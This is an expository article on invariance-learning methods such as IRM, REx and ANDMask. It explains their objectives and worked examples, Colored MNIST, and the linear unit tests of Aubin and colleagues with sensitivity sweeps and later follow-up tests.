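# Testing whether invariance-learning methods work: unit tests, sensitivity sweeps, benchmarks and reporting

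## What invariance-learning methods claim to do

Invariance learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build predictors that keep working when conditions change. Its methods train on data from several sources and try to keep only the relationships between inputs and target that hold in every source. The idea comes from the study of causation, where a relationship that holds under many different conditions is more likely to be causal than one that appears in a single dataset. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), dates from 2019, and several rivals followed in 2020. These methods belong to the wider field of domain generalisation, which covers any attempt to train on several domains and predict well on one not seen in training.

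### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, motivated the method with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on these pictures can reach a low error by classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

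A single pool of photographs may not be enough to tell whether cows should be recognized by the grass around them or by their shape. Knowing where the pictures came from helps. Suppose they come from two countries, and that cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from the first country and 90% from the second. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but differs between them, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same. Each country is an *environment* (or domain), one of several data sources or conditions that pose the same prediction task. The shape is an *invariant feature*, an input whose relationship to the target is the same in every environment. The grass is a *spurious feature*, an input that predicts the target in training but whose relationship to it changes between environments.

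Ordinary training discards information about environments. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard baseline, pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error over the pool. With equal numbers of cow pictures from the two countries, 85% of the cows in the pool appear on grass, but the pooled data don't show that this figure varies by country. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets has the same effect. For example, the NIST handwriting collection came from different writers under different conditions. When the popular MNIST set of digit images was drawn from it, its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

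Environments also have to differ in a useful way. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while a split on some arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or break the invariant relationship itself. Researchers disagree about how much variation a learner needs. In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) argued that a second environment is unnecessary, because if grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, it cannot be what makes something a cow. This amounts to treating every picture as its own environment, and they acknowledged that a few mislabelled pictures might then lead the learner to discard the features of cows too.

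### The IRM problem and its practical form

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R^e for the risk in environment e, meaning the average loss there. The IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

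The problem has two levels. The inner level is the constraint, which requires that no classifier on top of Φ does better in any environment than the shared classifier w. The outer level searches the representations that allow such a w for the one with the lowest total risk. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average target for any given value of the representation must be the same in every environment. A representation that encodes grass violates this constraint because the chance that a grassy picture shows a cow differs between the countries.

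Solving this directly is hard, since every candidate Φ calls for a separate optimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical form, IRMv1, and experiments on "IRM" typically run this version:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\,R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\,\Big].$$

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a scalar that multiplies its output. The first term is the risk in environment e. When λ is zero, only this term remains, so the objective is ERM with the environments weighted equally.

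The second term checks whether 1 is the best multiplier for the model's outputs in environment e. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in that environment, the gradient at 1 is not zero and the objective adds a penalty. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. Training leaves the multiplier w, a "dummy" classifier, fixed at 1, so the penalty works only by changing Φ. A larger penalty weight λ makes the objective favor invariance more strongly over low average error.

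Fixing w at 1 matters because if both parts could change, training could shrink one and enlarge the other to match, driving the penalty toward zero without changing the predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this restriction loses nothing for linear predictors. For neural networks it is weaker than the original constraint, because the penalty only detects errors that rescaling the output would fix, and a predictor can fail to be invariant in other ways. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

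### A three-variable example

The same paper gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. Three variables arise in order:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y, the target, is X₁ plus fresh noise, also with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The value of σ² depends on the environment, and there are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20.

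A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever the value of σ², but the coefficients in a regression on both inputs change with the environment. X₁ is an estimate of Y with error variance σ², and X₂ is an estimate of Y with error variance 1. The best combination weights each in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, so the coefficients are 1/(σ²+1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ²+1) on X₂.

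| Regression on | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

ERM goes wrong here because the spurious variable, X₂, is by far the better predictor in training, as the last column shows. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, with errors of about 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other. The invariant predictor's total training error is sixteen times as large.

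The benefit of using X₁ alone appears in new environments. At σ² = 0.1, the pooled predictor has an error of about 0.88, while the regression on X₁ alone has an error of 0.1. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow environments that change X₂ directly, such as by setting it to a million. The pooled predictor then predicts a Y of about 940,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone does not change. Minimizing error in the worst training environment, a common alternative to minimizing average error, does not help, because it amounts to reweighting the same two environments and leaves a weight between 0.909 and 0.952 on X₂.

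The IRMv1 penalty does detect the difference. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the dummy classifier is twice the average of Φ(Φ − Y). For the pooled predictor, it is +0.59 in the first environment, where shrinking the output would reduce the error, and −0.59 in the second, where enlarging it would. These gradients cancel in the pooled data but not in the penalty, which squares them before adding. For the regression on X₁ alone, both gradients are exactly zero. The only other linear predictor with two zero gradients is the one that always outputs zero, and the risk term rules it out because its total error is 60, against 30 for the regression on X₁.

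Whether the invariant predictor scores better than the pooled predictor under IRMv1 depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses. The objective is 30 for the regression on X₁ and about 1.9 + 0.69λ for the pooled predictor, so the pooled predictor scores better when λ is below roughly 41. The right range for λ depends on the scale of the errors.

From such cases, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that robust training covers conditions between those seen in training, while IRM extrapolates to conditions outside them. They proved this for linear problems with enough sufficiently varied environments, and the number needed grows with the number of inputs. They had no matching proof for nonlinear models. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) later constructed a simple setting in which IRM selects the invariant predictor that generalises worse.

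### Colored MNIST

For a nonlinear test Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, which became the standard task for this family of methods. It turns the MNIST digits into a two-class problem with a misleading colour, in three steps:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label.
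3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% at test.

Because of the second step, a model that recognises every digit perfectly and ignores colour agrees with the final label only 75% of the time, in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a rule that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy in training but falls to 10% at test. As in the three-variable example, the spurious feature predicts the label better in training, so minimising training error alone favours it.

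Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the task and averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape alone (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

The ERM model classifies mostly by colour. Its training accuracy exceeds 85%, the most that any general rule could average over the two training environments, so it must also have fitted some of the noise in individual images. IRM's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. Its test accuracy is still about six points below that of the greyscale model, which receives no colour information.

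This large effect did much to make the method well known, but it comes from one dataset, with one pair of training environments and one test environment that reverses the cue almost completely.

### Other definitions of invariance

The rivals of IRM share its aim and differ in what they hold constant across environments.

- Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, before IRM, searches for a subset of the input variables whose regression leaves errors with the same distribution in every environment.
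- Risk extrapolation (REx), from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises the variance of the risks across training environments.
- Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?*, penalises the variance of the risk gradients instead.
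- ANDMask, from Parascandolo and colleagues, updates the model only in directions where the gradients of most environments have the same sign.
- IRM-Game, which Ahuja and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each environment its own predictor and uses the ensemble of them to learn the representation.

These requirements differ, so a problem that suits one may not suit another. In the three-variable example, the regression on X₁ has errors of 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in the second environment. Invariant causal prediction rejects this regression because its errors differ. REx does worse, because the only linear predictor with equal risks in both environments copies X₂, the spurious variable, with an error of 1 in each. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the general weakness that REx cannot distinguish noise in the data from a poor fit, but they claim it has an advantage when the distribution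 of the inputs also shifts. So a method's failure on one small problem may reflect its definition of invariance more than the quality of its algorithm. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) tested IRMv1, IGA and ANDMask on six small linear problems, and none of the three passed all six.

### From a good score to evidence

Results since 2019 are mixed. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), a co-inventor of IRM, calls the empirical evidence for it over ERM "limited", citing among other work DomainBed, the benchmark study he published with Gulrajani in 2021. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested text classification under controlled conditions. They planted shortcuts in three datasets by three mechanisms and reversed the shortcuts at test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset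 and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the result may not hold for full training.

Part of the difficulty is that models can reach the same test score in different ways. On Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour entirely and misreads about one digit in six would score 66.9%, as would a model that reads every digit correctly but goes by colour on one image in eight. Only the first has the invariance that IRM is meant to produce, since the second still uses the spurious feature. The original training accuracy was about four points above the test accuracy, which hints at some remaining use of colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each model output in each environment. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM but did not coincide, especially at extreme outputs,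 which they put down to having few examples there. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, later warned that a badly chosen test environment can give "a false sense of invariance".

The model with the lowest test score can even be the one that relies least on a misleading feature. In a further experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. Over the whole test set, ERM scored 73.9%, IRM with λ = 10 scored 74.5%, and IRM with λ = 100 scored 70.4%. They then compared each review as written with a copy containing the misleading name. The name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points and that of IRM with λ = 100 by only 4.9, though opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancel in the second figure. On these numbers,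 the lowest-scoring model probably relied least on the names.

In a linear problem, researchers can check whether a method ignores spurious inputs by looking at the weights it gives them. Arjovsky and colleagues did this with larger versions of the three-variable example. A neural network trained on photographs has no such weights to inspect. Its output is only a label, and Lopez-Paz notes that an observer can learn little from a label about the mechanism behind it. Showing that a method ignores spurious features in such a network therefore takes more evidence than one good score.

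## Building unit tests with known answers

A method is easier to judge on a problem whose answer is known in advance. In software engineering, a *unit test* runs a small piece of a program on an input for which the programmer already knows the correct output. Aubin and colleagues applied this idea to invariance learning in a short paper for a causality workshop at the NeurIPS conference. Each of their six linear problems has a known solution and tests a specific ability. Three of the five authors had also written the original IRM paper, so the tests did not come from critics of IRM.

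In all six problems, an input is a list of ten numbers, of which five are invariant features (x_inv) and five are spurious (x_spu). Equations generate the data, and some of their constants change between environments. Because the experimenters wrote the equations, they know which features a correct predictor should use. A bad score therefore can't come from wrong labels or an unnoticed shortcut, as it might with photographs.

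### Shuffling, the oracle and scrambling

For each problem and environment, Aubin and colleagues draw training, validation and test sets from the same equations. They then shuffle the spurious features in the test set, so that each example keeps its own target and invariant features but gets the five spurious values of another example picked at random. The spurious features keep the same overall distribution but no longer carry any information about the target. Shuffling therefore adds noise to the output of a predictor that uses them and doesn't affect one that ignores them.

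The three-variable example shows how large the effect can be. In the environment with σ² = 10, shuffling the spurious variable X₂ raises the pooled predictor's mean squared error from 0.92 to about 37, which is worse than the error of 20 from always predicting zero. The regression on X₁ alone has an error of 10 whether or not X₂ is shuffled.

Colored MNIST uses a harsher test, in which the colour mostly points to the wrong label. A model that relies on the colour rule from training scores very poorly, but one that had learned the opposite rule would score well. When the spurious features are shuffled instead, using them in either direction does not help.

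A test error also needs a baseline, because some problems contain noise that no predictor can remove. Aubin and colleagues therefore train an *oracle predictor*, which is ordinary ERM on data whose spurious features are random in the training and validation sets as well as the test set. Those features don't help the oracle predict, so its test error shows the best score attainable without them. (The term *oracle selection* is unrelated and means choosing hyperparameters with data from the test environment.) If a method fails where the oracle succeeds, the spurious features are the likely cause, but if both fail, the model or the optimiser may be too weak for the problem.

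The last device is a random rotation. In the three base problems, the correct solution uses five of the ten input columns, and a brute-force search over all 1,024 subsets of columns, as in invariant causal prediction, could find it. Aubin and colleagues therefore add a "scrambled" version of each problem, marked with an "s", in which they multiply every input by a random rotation matrix that is the same in all environments. Each observed column then mixes invariant and spurious features, so selecting columns no longer works. A linear predictor can still undo the rotation, which leaves the attainable error unchanged, but the method now has to find the right directions in the data. This is closer to working with photographs, where no single pixel contains a cow's shape.

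### Regression from causes and effects

The first problem, Example 1, extends the three-variable example to lists of five numbers. In environment e, the equations are

$$x_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2),\quad \tilde y\sim\mathcal N(W_{yx}\,x_{\text{inv}},\sigma_e^2),\quad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(W_{xy}\,\tilde y,1),\quad y=\tfrac{2}{d}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde y .$$

Here d is the total number of features, W_yx and W_xy are matrices of random weights, and the last equation rescales the sum of the entries of ỹ to give a single target. The invariant features cause the target, which in turn causes the spurious features. The noise level σ_e² is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the first three environments, and is drawn at random between 0.01 and 10 for any further environment.

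This test checks whether a method can tell causes from effects by comparing environments. The effects carry information about the target that the causes lack, so a method has to give up some training accuracy to ignore the effects. Aubin and colleagues designed the test so that several older approaches would not apply. Domain-adversarial methods look for features with the same distribution in every environment, which rules out the causes here because their variance changes. Invariant causal prediction fails, as it did in the three-variable example, because the errors vary with σ_e². Methods that match feature distributions separately within each class are hard to extend to a continuous target. Aubin and colleagues expected IRM to solve this problem, but Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found IRM's results on linear tests highly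 unstable when they changed the true regression weights.

### Cows and camels

Example 2 turns the cow and camel story into numbers. Let s be the share of cows in an environment and p the probability that an animal stands on its usual background. The equations first draw an animal and a background, and then the features:

$$x_{\text{inv}}=0.01\,(\pm\mathbf 1+\varepsilon),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=\pm\mathbf 1+\varepsilon',\qquad y=1\ \text{ if }\ \mathbf 1^{\top}x_{\text{inv}}>0,\ \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

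The sign in x_inv is plus for a cow and minus for a camel, and the sign in x_spu is plus for grass and minus for sand. ε and ε′ are small random noise. The three environments have p = 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and s = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Unlike in the first problem, the invariant features determine the label completely, so the background adds no information about the label once the animal is known.

This test checks whether a method can find a weak signal that predicts the label perfectly alongside a strong signal that predicts it almost perfectly. The animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so they need weights a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the output. Gradient descent takes a long time to reach such large weights, and most regularisation discourages them. The background gives the right answer for 97% of the pooled training data. With 10,000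 examples per environment, only 900 of the 30,000 examples show an animal on the wrong background.

Because of those 900 examples, a classifier that uses only the background can't reach zero training error, so in principle ERM should eventually learn to use the animal. In practice this may take far too long. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) analyses a version with one animal feature and one background feature, where gradient descent approaches the ideal classifier, but slowly. In one worked case, adding a penalty (explained below) reduces the background weight to a thousandth of the animal weight. After the same training time, ERM's background weight is still at least 9% of its animal weight.

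The IRMv1 penalty is a weak remedy here because the link between background and animal varies only a little between environments. A predictor that uses only the background does best on the pooled data when it is 97% confident in every answer. At that confidence, its gradients with respect to the dummy classifier are +0.07, 0 and −0.07, and their squares add up to about 0.01. A predictor that uses only the animal and is always right would do better with more confidence, so at 97% its gradient is −0.10 in every environment, and the squares add up to about 0.03. At this stage of training, the penalty on the correct predictor is more than three times as large as the penalty on the spurious one. The correct predictor's penalty approaches zero only as the weights grow much larger.

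Aubin and colleagues warned that penalties based on training error might allow spurious solutions, especially when there are many spurious features and a model can use them to fit the training set perfectly. A related, general theorem in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a predictor that relies on spurious features can still satisfy a slightly relaxed IRMv1 constraint if the training environments are very similar and those features give a low training loss.

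### A small invariant margin

Example 3 is a linear version of a problem with spiral-shaped classes from Parascandolo and colleagues. The label y is a fair coin toss, and both kinds of feature depend on it:

$$x_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(\pm 0.1\cdot\mathbf 1,\ 0.1),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(\pm\mu_e,\ 0.1),\qquad \mu_e\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The signs are plus for y = 0 and minus for y = 1. The direction that separates the classes is the same in every environment for the invariant features, but it changes for the spurious features because each environment has its own random vector μ_e.

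The difficulty comes from the *margin*, the distance between the examples and the boundary that separates the classes. The centre of each class is only about 0.22 from the boundary in the invariant features, and typically about ten times as far in the spurious features. A boundary based on the spurious features can therefore separate the training data almost perfectly, but a boundary that works everywhere has to use the invariant features, which always leave some errors. Aubin and colleagues point out that the correct answer here is invariant but not causal, because the label generates the features.

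The problem is even harder with few environments. A linear rule based on the spurious features has five weights. With three environments, the weights can be set so that the class centres are equally far from the boundary in all three. Since the noise is also the same everywhere, the rule's output then has exactly the same relationship to the label in every training environment. The rule has a larger margin than the correct rule and satisfies the invariance requirement just as fully, so invariance alone cannot rule it out. This remains true with up to five environments, one for each spurious feature.

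### Results with three environments

In the default setting, each problem has three environments, five invariant and five spurious dimensions, and 10,000 samples per environment. For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a model with each for 10,000 steps using the Adam optimiser. They kept the setting with the lowest validation error and measured its error on the shuffled test sets. The validation data are not shuffled, so choosing hyperparameters this way can favour models that use the spurious features. They repeated the process 50 times with fresh data, which meant training 1,000 models for each method on each problem and was feasible only because the models are so small.

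Averaging their results over the three environments gives these test errors. The first two rows are mean squared errors, and the others are misclassification rates.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, causes and effects | 13.36 | 11.15 | 17.47 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| 1s, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 17.68 | 11.24 | 10.45 |
| 2, cows and camels | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
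| 2s, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3, small margin | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3s, scrambled | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

IRMv1 and ANDMask perform close to the oracle on the first problem, but no method does on the other two. IGA does worse than ERM even on the first. The error levels for the first and third problems don't match the paper's printed equations, but all methods used the same data, so comparisons within a row are still valid.

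The average error for the first problem mostly reflects the two noisier environments. In the least noisy one, the oracle has an error of 0.05, ANDMask 0.11, IRMv1 0.20 and ERM 1.62. IRMv1 removes most of ERM's excess error there, but its error is still four times the oracle's. The averages of 11.15 and 10.42 don't show this difference.

The oracle's perfect score on the cow problem shows that a linear model with this optimiser and this amount of training can learn the large weights it needs when the background is of no help. The other methods fail because they can use the background instead.

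### Checking what the cow scores mean

An error of 0.45 could mean that a model has learned almost nothing or that it has thoroughly learned the wrong thing. We can use the known equations to tell which.

Consider a predictor that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. In the unshuffled data it is wrong whenever an animal stands on the unusual background, so its error is 1 − p, or 5%, 3% and 1% in the three environments. After shuffling, the background is independent of the animal. The predictor is then wrong if a cow happens to receive sand or a camel happens to receive grass. Write g for the share of grassy backgrounds, which is ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). The error is

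$$s(1-g)+(1-s)g .$$

In the first environment, g is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32, so the error is 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.428. The same steps for the other two environments give the fourth row of this table.

| | First environment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cows | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share of grass | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Background-only error before shuffling | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
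| Background-only error after shuffling | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IRMv1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IGA | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| ANDMask | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| All four methods, scrambled version | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

IRMv1 and IGA match the background-only predictor to two decimals in all three environments, and in the scrambled version all four methods do. The errors in the first and third environments are below one half only because shuffling keeps the share of each background. Where most animals are camels, most backgrounds are still sand, so a background rule is right slightly more than half the time. Random guessing would give an error of 0.50 in every environment, and always giving the same answer would give 0.30 in one of the outer environments and 0.70 in the other. The failing methods have therefore almost certainly learned only the background rule.

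ERM does slightly better on the unscrambled version, which suggests that it has learned a little of the animal signal. The optimiser may be the reason. Adam takes steps of similar size for every weight, even if its feature is tiny, so the animal weights can grow about as fast as the background weights. After a rotation, no weight belongs to the animal features alone, so this advantage disappears.

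### Varying the environments and the spurious features

All these results come from one configuration. Aubin and colleagues also ran two *sensitivity sweeps*, repeating the tests while varying one setting over a range.

The first sweep varied the number of environments from two to ten, with five invariant and five spurious dimensions throughout. Adding environments helped a lot on the small-margin problem. On the unscrambled version, both IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. At that point, a rule based on the spurious features generally can't treat all environments equally, so a method that checks for invariance can detect it. Spurious rules can still fit the training data, however. With six random vectors μ_e in five dimensions, some spurious rule puts the class centres on the correct side in all six environments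 in 31 of 32 draws, and with ten environments it does so in half of them. A method that uses only training accuracy can therefore still learn a spurious rule when a method that compares environments would not.

Of the two successful methods, IRMv1 did equally well on the scrambled version, but ANDMask collapsed, probably because it checks gradient signs one weight at a time. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) describes this check in detail. In the unscrambled problem, each weight belongs to one feature. The gradients for an invariant feature agree in sign, while those for a spurious feature often disagree because μ_e points in a random direction each time, so ANDMask blocks the right weights. After a rotation, every weight mixes both kinds of feature, and blocking individual weights no longer separates them.

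This account also fits ANDMask's middling score in the default setting. With three environments, each spurious column has a 1/4 probability of having the same sign in all of them, so at least one of the five columns gets past the mask in about 76% of draws. If ANDMask solved the problem whenever no spurious column got past and scored at chance otherwise, its average error would be about 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between repetitions. Aubin and colleagues report errors that average 0.34 across the three environments, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in each. With six environments, the probability that at least one column gets past falls to about 15%, which is consistent with the improvement in the sweep.

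On the cow problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask still failed with more environments, and plain ERM did better than both. Adding environments greatly improved IGA on the unscrambled version but not at all on the scrambled one. Someone who tested only the unscrambled version could easily have concluded that IGA can solve the problem with enough environments. On the first problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask stayed close to the oracle with and without scrambling.

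The second sweep kept three environments and five invariant dimensions and varied the number of spurious dimensions. On the first problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask coped with extra spurious features, but a single one made IGA fail. On the small-margin problem, every method got worse as spurious dimensions were added, as one would expect, since each new dimension adds a weight that a spurious rule can use. The cow problem showed the same decline until there were as many spurious dimensions as invariant ones.

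### Methods that solve the problems

A hard test is more informative if some method can pass it without being given the answer. Two later papers report methods that pass parts of this test.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck* divides the problems by how much the invariant features reveal about the target. In the cow problem they are fully informative, because the animal determines the label. In the other two they are only partly informative, because the spurious features contain additional information about the target. The paper argues that these cases need different remedies. For the fully informative case, it adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output. The penalty is based on the idea of an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little as possible beyond what the prediction needs. Among predictors that classify the training data equally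 well, the penalty favours one that uses only the animal, because adding the background makes the output vary more. The paper combines the penalty with ERM (IB-ERM) and with IRM (IB-IRM) and reruns all six tests under the original protocol, with three environments and with six.

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
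| 2s | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 2s | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

IB-ERM matches or nearly matches the oracle on the cow problem without any invariance penalty. It has little effect on the first problem, where its error with three environments is 12.96, against 13.36 for ERM and 11.15 for IRM. On the small-margin problem with six environments, IRM does best of the four methods, but its standard deviation of 0.18 is larger than its average error, so some repetitions must have gone badly. IB-IRM, which is supposed to combine the strengths of IB-ERM and IRM, solves the cow problem with three environments but fails with six, so testing only three would have missed the failure.

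The background-only calculation also applies to this rerun. Extra environments in the cow problem draw p between 0.9 and 1 and s between 0.3 and 0.7, and averaging the error formula over these ranges gives 0.476. Including the three fixed environments brings the expected average error to 0.46. IRM has this error on both versions, and ERM has it on the scrambled version.

The rerun uses the published code, so it is not an independent replication. Its three-environment averages for ERM and IRM on the first problem match the original ones to two decimals. The rerun also shows how the oracle helps interpret a large error. With six environments, IRM's error on the first problem is 23.04 with a standard deviation of 40.64, because some of the new environments are far noisier than the original three. The oracle's error is similar, at 22.21 with a standard deviation of 39.25.

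*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces two algorithms that look for the invariant directions directly. The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. These averages differ only along spurious directions, so the algorithm finds the directions in which they are the same and trains an ordinary classifier on those alone. For Gaussian data and unlimited samples, the paper proves that this works once there are more environments than spurious dimensions. On the small-margin problem, with and without scrambling, ISR-Mean matched the oracle when there were more than five environments. The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares variances instead of averages and needs only two environments, but it cannot identify the spurious directions in the original problem because the noise has the same variance in every environment.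 The paper therefore adds a version in which the spurious noise varies, and there ISR-Cov matches the oracle with two or more environments. Both algorithms benefit from assumptions that resemble the equations used to generate the test data. Their success shows that the training data contain enough information to find the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on other kinds of data.

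### Later tests built on the same design

Other researchers soon revised the problems. In *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (2022), De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo showed that established algorithms could solve one of the six with better hyperparameter tuning. They proposed a harder set, on which ANDMask did best of the methods they tried. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), an extended version of the ISR paper, adds a regression test and a test with more than two classes. Some papers run only part of the set or change it. For example, *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) makes the background a perfect predictor in training.

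Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to borrow the design more often than the six problems. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) also generates linear data with known invariant features, but it randomises the structure of the problem as well as the numbers. It puts the target and the features in a random order in which each variable can depend on those before it, and the features that come before the target are invariant. Each new environment then disturbs a random selection of the features, and the experimenter can vary what fraction is disturbed. A method can't do well across many such draws by suiting one set of equations. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varies how much the environments differ in a linear problem. Both ERM and IRM improved as the environments became more diverse, and IRM gained more in accuracy on the worst-off group.

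Known answers can also expose faults in the tools for finding invariance. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) needed a statistical test of whether the relationship between a set of features and the target is the same in all environments. The paper tried several candidate tests on the true causes of the target, whose relationship to the target is invariant by construction, so every rejection was a false alarm. Environments often contain different ranges of feature values, and the main risk was that a test would mistake this for a change in the relationship. The best test compares examples with similar feature values. It raised false alarms in 6.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the type of equation. The rate was above the intended level for two of the three types, so the paper calls the test only "approximately calibrated".

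## Varying the scale of the true relationship

A unit test specifies numerical values as well as a structure, and which method performs best can depend on those values. One of them is the size of the true regression weights, which determine how strongly the causes affect the target. Xiao and Madhyastha changed this size and found that the ranking of IRM and ERM reversed. Their short paper does not establish why, but the main candidate explanations are simple enough to check by hand on the three-variable example.

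### The experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this test, a regression on the target's causes and effects, and the first linear unit test adapts it. One matrix holds the weights from the causes to the target, and another holds the weights from the target to the effects, which are the spurious features. The model predicts the sum of the target's coordinates, so the correct solution has one weight for each cause and a zero for each effect.

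Xiao and Madhyastha ran this problem in four settings, which combine two choices:

- The data either include a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences the causes, the target and the effects, or they don't.
- The noise that changes between environments is either the noise in the target or the noise in the effects. The other noise stays constant.

They complained that earlier tests set all the true weights on the causes to one. Such tests might suit IRMv1 by accident, because it fixes its dummy classifier at 1. The complaint only partly fits the earlier tests. Arjovsky and colleagues describe their weights as Gaussian, but a published version of the code sets both matrices to the identity, which gives every cause a weight of one. Aubin and colleagues drew Gaussian weights, but always at the same scale.

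Xiao and Madhyastha therefore drew every entry of both matrices from a Gaussian centred on zero, with a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. They meant the larger scale to resemble the original weights, although the probability they quote to support this doesn't fit the distribution. They compared only IRM and ERM, and IRM did better in all four settings at 0.35 but worse in all four at 0.1. They consider a change of this size realistic, because the strength of a true relationship can differ between applications even when the features are normalised.

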